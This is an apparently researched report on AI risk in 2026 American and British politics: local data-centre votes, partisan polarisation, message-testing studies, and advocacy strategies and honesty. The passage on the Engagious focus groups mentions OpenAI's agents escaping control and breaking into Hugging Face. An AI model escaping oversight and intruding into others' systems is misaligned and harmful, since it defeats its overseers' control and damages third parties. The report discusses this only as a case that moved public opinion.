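The local votes were about how data centres affect the people who live near them. When Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, knocked on doors, people raised utility bills and data centres "almost every time", according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Pollution was another grievance, especially in Black communities. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* found that local voters focused on electricity demand, the size of the buildings and having a say in the decision. Many of the measures apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts. Such a limit may protect a town's power supply, but a company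 can still train a dangerous model somewhere else. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, nearly 77% voted for a ban, but Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition to data centres there, says she isn't against AI.

The one town that voted the other way also had local reasons. In Harwood, North Dakota, which has roughly 800 people, about three-quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow industrial development. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against it, and a councillor warned that the town could lose the tax revenue from a data centre already under construction. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that even the measure's sponsor disliked its wording on the ballot and said he would have voted no. The result doesn't show that Harwood's voters think superintelligence is safe.

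The 44 votes weren't independent tests of national opinion either. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some were bans while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. WOWO counts 18 Ohio communities, but one, Wilmington, voted on four proposals, which would account for the difference. Nine of the 18 used measures modelled on the same proposed amendment to the state constitution. Other outlets give totals of 41 or "nearly 40" measures nationwide, but on every count, all but one of the decided votes went against data centres.

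AI seems to have been a common secondary concern in the election, and few voters put it first. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but even more called corruption and the cost of living major factors. That poll didn't make people choose between issues. When the New York Times and Siena asked people before the election to name the most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

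Campaigns treated AI in much the same way. Democrats spent more on advertisements about technology and AI than on those about crime, and most often attacked Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their own links to data centres. Hashim and colleagues mention only one advertisement about extinction, shown in Montana, in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause it. To find out whether that message wins votes, a campaign would have to randomly assign some voters to see it and others to see an advertisement about electricity bills.

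### Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue?

Opinion on an issue is polarised when supporters of rival parties hold very different views, and it is polarising when the gap between them grows. Researchers distinguish this from affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party's supporters. That dislike can polarise opinion on an issue. For example, a Republican with no opinion about AI may decide that the danger is a hoax because people he dislikes believe in it.

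General worry about AI was not partisan at the end of 2025. A Pew survey published that November found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if doing so slows development. A majority of Republicans also oppose new data centres in their own communities.

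The partisan gap is much larger on extinction. In the October 2026 poll mentioned earlier, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of it. Comparing this with Pew's near-zero gap doesn't show a trend, because Pew asked about daily life, and a person can worry about chatbots and schools without expecting humanity to die out. Showing a trend would require asking both parties the same question before and after Trump's attacks.

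Climate change shows how quickly the parties can move apart. In the late 1990s Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun, but by 2008 the gap was more than 30 points. It opened even though some prominent Republicans supported action, including John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential candidate, who had co-written a bill to cap emissions. Hawley's interest in rogue AI is therefore only mildly reassuring. The fear of acting alone also arose over climate change. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that made demands of rich countries but not of developing ones such as China.

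Trump is now explicitly asking his supporters to think of AI warnings as they think of climate warnings. Divided government will probably add to the partisan pressure. If Democrats pass an AI bill and he vetoes it, Republicans in Congress will have to side publicly with him or with the Democrats, and voters who rarely think about AI will learn which position their party takes.

But AI differs from climate change in ways that make a similar divide less likely. Limits on carbon emissions threatened jobs in coal and oil regions, many of which came to vote Republican, whereas data centres have angered both Republican and Democratic towns. Republican voters also already distrust the industry their president is defending. For now, supporters of the two parties hold similar views on whether AI is worrying and whether the government should regulate it, but differ more on whether it could end humanity.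 A legislator who wants Republican votes for an audit law may do better not to mention extinction, even if it is her reason for proposing the law.

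## Which messages change minds

Some campaigners who want people to take AI risk seriously talk about extinction, while others prefer to start with AI's effects on jobs or children. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have tested both kinds of message on volunteers. The results seem to conflict, but the tests often measured different things, and few were strong enough to settle the question.

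### How a message test works

In a message test, a researcher shows people a text or a video and checks whether their answers to a question change. Suppose she asks 1,000 people how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. She then randomly assigns half of them to read an article warning about AI and the other half to read one about gardening, and asks everyone again. The numbers in the table are invented.

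| | Average estimate before | Straight after | A month later | Wrote to a legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the warning | 15% | 21% | 18% | 3% |
| Read about gardening | 15% | 19% | 17% | 3% |

If she had tested only the people who read the warning, she would have reported that it raised their estimates by six points. But the gardening group's estimates rose by four points, although its article never mentioned AI. Answering the question once may have set people thinking, or they may have guessed what she hoped to find. The effect of the warning is the difference between the two changes:

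(21 − 15) − (19 − 15) = 2 points.

After a month, a difference of only one point remains ((18 − 15) − (17 − 15) = 1), and people who read the warning are no more likely than the others to have written to a legislator.

A strong test has all four parts of this design:

- **Random assignment** makes the groups alike on average. If people could choose what to read, the worried ones might choose the warning.
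- **A control group** shows how far answers would have moved without the message.
- **A delayed follow-up** shows whether the change outlasts the survey.
- **A measure of action** shows whether people will do something that takes more effort than ticking a box.

In a persuasion study, the control group should do something similar to the group that gets the message, but without the message itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had its control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. It also registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

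Action is expensive to measure because so few people act. Suppose a message raises the share who write to a legislator from 3% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about

7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,300

people in each group. None of the tests of AI warnings described below was that large, and none reported either a later follow-up or a count of what people did.

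### Arguments and articles, 2023 to early 2025

The earliest results are now mainly of historical interest. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study in which 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards. The study had no control group, so some of the 6.8-point rise may have had other causes.

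The observatory, which campaigns to make such risks better known, also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause extinction. It reported that awareness had increased in 40% of them, counting anyone who moved AI up their list or newly added it. It didn't subtract people who moved AI down, so random changes in people's answers could only raise the figure.

People change their answers in both directions after reading an argument. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, showed each of them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main poll 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. It is not certain that the arguments had any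 effect, because if those who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as this one (roughly 100 people to 75) would occur about 7% of the time.

AI Impacts ran four polls with about 570 people in all. In the first, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates of AI risk, often after saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and only seven raised them. That poll had listed counterarguments under each argument. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This matters outside surveys because people who hear a warning about AI usually hear someone dismiss it as well.

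One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which AI Impacts presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the top for how compelling people found it, but third from the bottom for how much it raised their estimates of the risk. People's opinion of an argument is apparently a poor guide to how much it changes their minds. AI Impacts calls its work "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors, but it had little reason to invent a result that made its own arguments look weak.

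A pilot study from early 2025, Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, seems far more encouraging. Wilson gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. That figure relies on people's own judgment of how the text affected them, because Wilson did not measure their concern beforehand. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", and only one was "less concerned". A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

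Stories also did well in a larger study from about 2023, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Tabi Ward and her colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim and others gave statistics. Concern rose after both, but more after the versions with a victim. The study had no control group reading about something else, so the rise itself may be overstated. The gap between the two versions is more trustworthy, because everyone answered the same questions before and after reading.

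The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only story about a hypothetical future event, so a danger can seem vivid before it has happened. But the story had a single victim whom people could imagine, and it is hard to present human extinction that way.

### Jobs and children against extinction

The best-known case for talking about something other than extinction is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), from the Seismic Foundation, the group of marketers who work on AI safety. It argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should begin with harms people can picture in their own lives. On October 20 and 21, 2025, the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs,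 mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each respondent answered 15 questions in a format called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. On average, a respondent saw each message a little more than three times. MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, much as a poll does when it asks for their top issues.

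Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. Most groups ranked existential risk worst or second-worst. People aged 18 to 24 gave it its best ranking, fourth out of six. The sample was reasonably large, and the researchers weighted it by age, education, presidential vote and other factors, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

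But a ranking can't show how well any message works. Suppose the jobs message would lead ten people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction message nine. A respondent who noticed the difference would rank jobs above extinction, just as she would if the extinction message led no one to sign. Researchers would need a control group to tell whether all 18 messages work or none do.

MaxDiff also relies on people to judge which messages would move them. Those judgments may be unreliable, since people found the music argument compelling even though it gave them no reason to worry. And with only three messages on each theme, one bad message can drag down the average. Mental health did poorly largely because of a message that began "AI was a good therapist", and without it the theme scored about zero, the middle of the scale. A different set of three messages about extinction might also have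 scored better, although probably not enough to match jobs.

The paper's focus groups raise another doubt. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. If that is typical, someone could pick the jobs message every time and still never contact a legislator. The researchers acknowledge that their wider plan is also uncertain. Anger about chatbots and children might lead to audits and safety tests that also help against catastrophe, or only to age limits.

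### Do people turn away from reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people so anxious that they defend themselves by holding on to their existing beliefs and avoiding or rejecting the reminder. The researchers infer that most people would notice a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

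Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid the subject of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death, yet they did better than those about inequality or mental health. When the focus groups discussed children, they kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that people find it hard to engage with a danger they can't relate to their own lives. This accounts for both the success of the messages about children and the failure of those about extinction.

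Research on fear appeals, messages that frighten people in order to change what they think or do, also counts against the theory. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation, a modest but useful amount. They worked better when they also told people how to deal with the danger, and the researchers found no conditions under which they backfired. In a later project, 21 laboratories tried and failed to reproduce a classic result of terror management theory, though defenders of the theory dispute how well the project tested it.

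Many of the fear appeals in that literature are about risks like smoking, where frightened people can protect themselves by quitting. People can't protect themselves from superintelligence that way, so the average result may not apply to warnings about it.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford from about 2023, describes an experiment that randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read an article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused on the risks, another emphasized hopeful efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

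| What people answered | Result |
|---|---|
| How high the risk is | The frightening article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | All three articles raised it, the hopeful one most, but not by a statistically significant margin over the others |
| Support for a six-month pause | The frightening article raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | The frightening and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

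Among people who read the frightening article, the share who called the risk extremely low was a third of that in the control group, while the share who called it extremely high rose from 2% to 9%. If fear of death made most people deny the danger, the share who called the risk extremely low should have risen. Readers also found the article less credible, which partly cancelled the effect of the fear. Support for regulation depended at least as much on whether people thought regulation would work as on how frightened they were, which fits what Tannenbaum and colleagues found about telling people what to do.

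Roniger's study is the best-designed test of fear about AI, but she asks readers to be cautious. She tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, so some of the differences may be due to chance. She used only one article for each mood and wrote all three herself, so something other than fear or hope may have caused the differences. She also measured what people intended to do, which often differs from what they do. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised test in which American parents read emotional letters about climate change, written by an AI as if from the future. The letters increased empathy, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour.

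### A talk, a reading packet and the Hugging Face story

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous polls taken at the start and end. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both polls. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

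This audience was unusual. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey, though the survey did not ask them to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are probably already interested in the danger. They had also just heard a speaker argue that AI might kill everyone, which may have pressured them to agree. That speaker was one of the two people who analysed their answers. Kestin and Soares admit most of these problems. They calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move upward than if they were equally likely to move in either direction. This makes chance a poor explanation but doesn't show how much of the movement came from the arguments.

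The headline figure also makes the change look larger than it was. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, but people chose from ranges, so this means only that the median moved from the "40–60%" range to the next one up. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as moving 20 points.

The most useful result is that scores rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject before, compared with three points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, none had a higher score afterwards and two had a lower one, but ten people are too few to support a general conclusion.

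Between January and May 2026, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence in safety tests. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, although that was the danger closest to the extinction argument.

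The change in answers about society is the more reliable of the two, because people answered the same question twice. The questions about safety tests were different before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so the questions themselves may have caused some of the drop in confidence. Four other groups, with 718 people in all, read neutral descriptions of AI and could have served as a control, but the researchers compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers.

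Only one of these tests used the attack on Hugging Face, and it began a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The July groups heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says that talk of catastrophe no longer struck people as fearmongering.

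A real incident may well be more convincing than a rich man's opinion, but Engagious changed other things at the same time. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed about themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes, or the different participants, might have helped. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid.

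Its participants also heard about jobs, data centres and harm to children before they heard about catastrophe. Engagious chose this order because it expected present concerns to make the rest more believable. It doesn't report trying the reverse order, so the result doesn't show that present harms have to come first.

### Messengers and names

Engagious found that conservatives distrusted warnings from chief executives, and AI Impacts found that an appeal to expert opinion was the worst of its arguments at raising people's estimates of AI risk. Both tests changed the content along with the speaker, so they don't isolate the effect of the messenger. AI Impacts' text gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts see, and one reader suggested that this lowered people's estimates, since the median participant had started at 11%.

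*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether the messenger matters by showing readers the same arguments about public policy and randomly telling them that an AI had written the text, that a human had, or nothing about its author. The AI label did not make the arguments less persuasive. A label such as "chief executive of an AI company" may matter more, because readers can see from it what the speaker stands to gain. Axios reports that people widely saw Evan Hubinger's September post about extinction as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing. The same words from a retired professor might have seemed more sincere, but nobody seems to have tested this.

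The evidence on names is better, though it only covers how much people like them. In late 2024, Rethink Priorities tested terms connected with effective altruism and found that longtermism was consistently less popular than the others, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did relatively well. People generally liked specific causes, such as AI safety and preparing for pandemics, better than effective altruism as a whole. *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?* describes a British pilot in which about 1,200 people rated such terms on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

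People can like a name less and still believe a warning associated with it. A direct test would show everyone the same warning, tell a random half that the speaker is an effective altruist, and compare how many in each group believe it. The Rethink Priorities results also predate the Pentagon's attacks, which may have given people who had never heard of effective altruism a reason to dislike it.

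"Safety", "security" and "superintelligence" need the same kind of test. Governments have switched between these words for political reasons, and campaigners have firm opinions about them, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that swaps one for another in an otherwise identical message about AI. The claim that "security" wins over conservatives is therefore still a guess.

### Why the results conflict

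Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we distinguish between believing in a danger, caring about it and acting on it. The Harvard talk, like Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction, may have strengthened belief in the danger, and Seismic's respondents may still find jobs more compelling. In the polls, too, most voters who expected extinction did not make AI a priority.

Belief in AI risk also does not always predict support for a policy. Roniger notes that Republicans already thought the risk higher but were less willing to support regulation. Engagious found that its participants supported six policies, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for incident reporting may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity, though a campaign for a long pause probably does.

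A sponsor's preferences can influence which outcome a message test measures. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people about AI that March. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that champions technological innovation, complains that the last slide of the report reveals its purpose, to find the rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". A message can win votes without making anyone better informed about AI, so such a test is much more useful to a candidate than to someone who wants people to understand the risk. The underlying answers may still be sound. The same survey found slightly more optimists than pessimists about AI's future, 44% to 41%, a result that a party running against AI would have little reason to invent.

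The safety groups also have preferences. Wilson already believed that public outreach was the most urgent work in AI safety, and concluded that it was highly effective. The Existential Risk Observatory wanted to raise awareness and used a measure of awareness that could only rise. Seismic's finding is somewhat more credible in this respect, because the least popular message was the one favoured by people who fear extinction. However, marketers also have an interest in concluding that a cause needs better marketing.

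Nearly all these tests were run before the summer of 2026, and some of their results may no longer hold. Loss of control was one of the dangers people found too abstract in October 2025, and there is now a real case to describe. But the arguments are also less new. In the Harvard test, the views of people who already knew a great deal changed a quarter as much as those of newcomers, and far fewer Americans are newcomers since Jacob Coxon's warning. Many Americans have also heard the president call the danger a hoax, so people who hear a message now hear the counterargument almost at once. AI Impacts' arguments lowered people's estimates under that condition.

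## Options for communicating risk credibly

Campaigners have to choose their words before anyone has run a decisive test of which messages work. They also need to keep people's trust for much longer than a survey lasts. There are four main strategies, and several groups combine them.

| Strategy | Who advocates it | Reasoning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State extinction risk plainly | MIRI, ControlAI | Officials will pass strong laws only if they understand the danger | Some listeners will dismiss the speaker |
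| Lead with jobs, children and other near harms | Seismic Foundation | People act on harms they can picture | The resulting laws may address only those harms |
| Speak of security and ordinary engineering | Center for AI Safety, in part | Officials already know how to handle attacks and faulty products | The danger may seem routine, or seem to come only from enemies |
| Build a broad coalition | Humans First, an advocacy group | Unions, churches and conservative groups have members and influence that researchers lack | Each partner can block a compromise |

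### The strategies in practice

MIRI chose the bluntest strategy in 2024. It wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it argues that politicians will do something so drastic only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. It fears that the usual bargaining would weaken a law until it no longer worked. It also claims that many people at other safety organisations agree with it in private but publish a weaker view. MIRI is willing to risk some officials not inviting it for a while because it hopes to gain a reputation for straight talk.

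ControlAI has had the best results with plain speech. Its staff briefed British parliamentarians and asked them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the first MPs and staffers who saw the text told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2026, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About 48.5% of those who had not yet signed when they met ControlAI later signed. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reported a rate of one in three a year earlier. Colleagues' signatures may have reassured later signers, but supporters had also begun introducing ControlAI to other parliamentarians, who may already have been sympathetic.

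Signers of the statement ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is less than the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. The statement's first sentence is that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI chief executives *have stated* that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and a signer can accept this without agreeing that it should be. The only danger signers assert themselves is that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. So the signatures are good evidence that the word "extinction" doesn't scare politicians away from a moderate request, but they don't show that half of those briefed would support a ban.

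Some politicians support a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for one that ControlAI had drafted, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a similar bill in Congress. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel".

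People who lead with near-term harms usually argue that these harms have the same cause as the larger danger. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that lost jobs, surveillance and data centres are the "symptoms", and that the disease is a group of investors and executives who are accountable to nobody. A voter who resents having no say in a data centre may then also object to a company building superintelligence without asking anyone. The Seismic Foundation's ranking of messages supports this strategy, but it can't show whether objecting to a data centre leads such a voter to object to superintelligence.

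One option is to frame AI risk in terms of security and engineering, treating AI as something that can fail and asking for the inspections and emergency powers that other dangerous technologies have. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* gives similar advice, recommending starting from shared values, speaking plainly, staying grounded in reality and keeping the conversation constructive. For example, an amendment that ControlAI helped to draft in March 2026 would let a British minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it. An MP can want such a power as a precaution without expecting extinction.

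Security language often suggests an enemy. An official who thinks the danger is terrorists or China may conclude that her country should build powerful AI faster. The speaker may also underestimate how much she already worries about AI. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* includes an account by Nate Soares, MIRI's president, of a dinner with an elected official. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had clearly misjudged him, though one unnamed official is weak evidence about politicians in general.

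Safety campaigners need partners partly because they are so few. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and Transformer described them as mostly men and nearly all white. Unions could speak for workers whose jobs are at risk, churches could reach people who would never read about AI alignment, and conservative groups could get a hearing from Republicans who would ignore Bernie Sanders. Such an alliance can be wide. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence.

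Support across parties also lasts longer. The Conservative Environment Network, a British group, fell from more than 130 MPs at its peak to 49 after the Conservatives lost heavily in the 2024 election. But a broad alliance is hard to direct. Leicht doubts that child-safety groups, unions and populists would ever agree to give up state AI laws in exchange for a federal law on catastrophic risk. They joined to defend those laws, and many of them care more about other issues than about superintelligence.

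### When extinction is the real concern

Campaigners who fear extinction but talk about children may be deceiving their audience, depending on what they say and leave out. For example, a hypothetical campaigner, Maria, might ask a parents' association to support a law requiring outside audits of AI models.

- She worries about chatbots harming children as well as about extinction, and begins with chatbots because the parents came to hear about them. This is only a choice of subject.
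- She doesn't mention that she wants the audits mainly because of superintelligence. This is misleading if it would affect the parents' decision, for instance because she would drop the child-safety rules to get the rest of the law passed.
- She tells them that children are her main concern. This is a lie.

She could avoid most of the problem by adding one sentence, "I also think AI could cause a much larger catastrophe, and these audits would help with both." Some parents might find that odd, but they would be more disturbed to read later that she had told donors something different. García Martínez, who says she doesn't change her message for Conservative or Labour politicians, gives the same advice about political parties, warning campaigners not to "make arguments others can't repeat".

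John Sherman, whose non-profit explains extinction risk to the public, wants safety advocates to take "side roads" such as concerns about children and data centres. But he told Transformer openly that extinction is his primary concern.

Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill that linked overriding state laws to murders and school shootings but did not mention the draft's safety provisions. Leicht thinks safety groups rejected the draft partly because they expected a better deal later. If he is right, the advertisements left out an important reason for the opposition. But he is inferring the strategy from outside, and the group may sincerely have opposed the draft for both reasons.

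Soares thinks that hiding the main concern also fails in practice. He had advised the people drafting SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, to be explicit about extinction. He thinks annual safety reports seemed too mild a proposal to come from people who believed everyone might die, so politicians looked for another motive and suspected regulatory capture. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly less controversial version might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations.

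Campaigners can make a modest request without looking suspicious if they explain what it is for. They can ask for safety reports, for example, and say that the reports might reveal a need for much stricter rules. Similarly, a doctor who fears cancer may begin by ordering a scan, and the patient doesn't suspect a hidden motive because the doctor explains what she is looking for.

### Claiming more than one believes

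MIRI's staff are honest when they say that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, because they believe it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would be dishonest to repeat that claim, but she could honestly say that she finds a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

Campaigners can also understate their fears. If an adviser thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe but tells a senator only about cyberattacks, the senator will have a false idea of what the adviser believes. MIRI's complaint about other groups is therefore fair, at least where it describes them correctly.

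Advice to speak boldly can lead people to overclaim. Soares observes that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of his concerns, and he recommends treating the danger as serious, sensible and widely recognised. This is useful advice about manner, but a nervous campaigner could easily read it as a call to sound certain. Soares says that courage refers to a message's content, not its tone, and that overconfidence can cause a backlash.

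Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, overstated his case in September 2026 when he wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would "do nothing" to reduce the threat. A slowdown would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI, which is Dario Amodei's reason for wanting one. Miotti may think that the time would be wasted or too short, but then he should say that a slowdown wouldn't be enough.

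García Martínez works for the same organisation and distrusts this style. She argues that sounding confident does little to earn trust in a parliament full of people trying to sell something. She prefers to show competence by knowing the details, saying how certain she is of each claim and admitting when a question is outside her field. She doesn't always manage this, since she presents it as settled that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, though many researchers dispute it.

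### What makes a warning believable

A costly signal is something an insincere person would be unlikely to do, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation. He left Anthropic after four months, and his shares would have started to vest after six, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of employees who fear extinction from AI would give up their shares to warn people, but only 0.1% of those who don't. A resignation like Coxon's would then multiply the odds that the speaker is sincere by 20. If the hope of fame raised the 0.1% to 0.5%, the odds would rise only fourfold. The resignation is evidence only about what Coxon believes, so it doesn't help show whether AI will kill anyone.

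Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. A slowdown would probably reduce their value, so his warning may be costing him money there too, although a critic who thinks fear helps sell AI would expect the warning to raise their value. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that his worry was about the future. This makes his story more believable, because someone making it up would probably have included a scandal.

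People who keep their jobs can send a similar signal by admitting something their employer would rather not publicize. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in supporting Coxon, acknowledged that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Speakers who disclose who pays them let listeners judge how far to trust them. The report on ControlAI's British campaign discloses at the start that lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. Readers then know to check their judgments, such as their claim that ControlAI was the fastest, or nearly the fastest, of nine British campaigns. It gained 125 signatures in 16 months, or about 94 a year. The campaign for a climate and nature bill, which they consider the closest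 comparison, gained about 45 a year. But only about half of ControlAI's 93 signers at Westminster were MPs, or roughly 35 a year, and a campaign for a referendum on the European Union gained the support of 87 MPs in its first year. That campaign had a wealthy chairman and a popular cause, so ControlAI's record is still impressive for three staff with no contacts.

Predictions add credibility only if people can check them before it is too late. One critic in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky has no good record of predicting AI progress. Yudkowsky's defence is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it, which the critic called a cop-out. Another commenter replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. Yudkowsky's defence could therefore hold in principle, but scientists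 have also tested climate models against decades of actual temperatures. MIRI could offer a similar test by predicting what AI systems will start doing in the next two years if its view is right.

Admitting a specific mistake is more persuasive than admitting that mistakes are possible. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it was "very likely" making some errors in its communications, which was an easy admission because it named none. Arvind Narayanan said exactly what he had got wrong when he gave up the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms. If a campaigner predicts a catastrophe by a certain date and it doesn't happen, she should say what she got wrong and whether her estimate of the risk has changed.

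Warnings are also more believable when they come from people outside the movement. Warnings from AI companies have an obvious credibility problem. Daniel Filan of METR compared the situation to the three biggest oil companies all having been founded by people deeply worried about climate change, and said one might suspect that something was going wrong. MIRI has a similar problem and would like to depend less on Yudkowsky as its public face. Sherman wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities.

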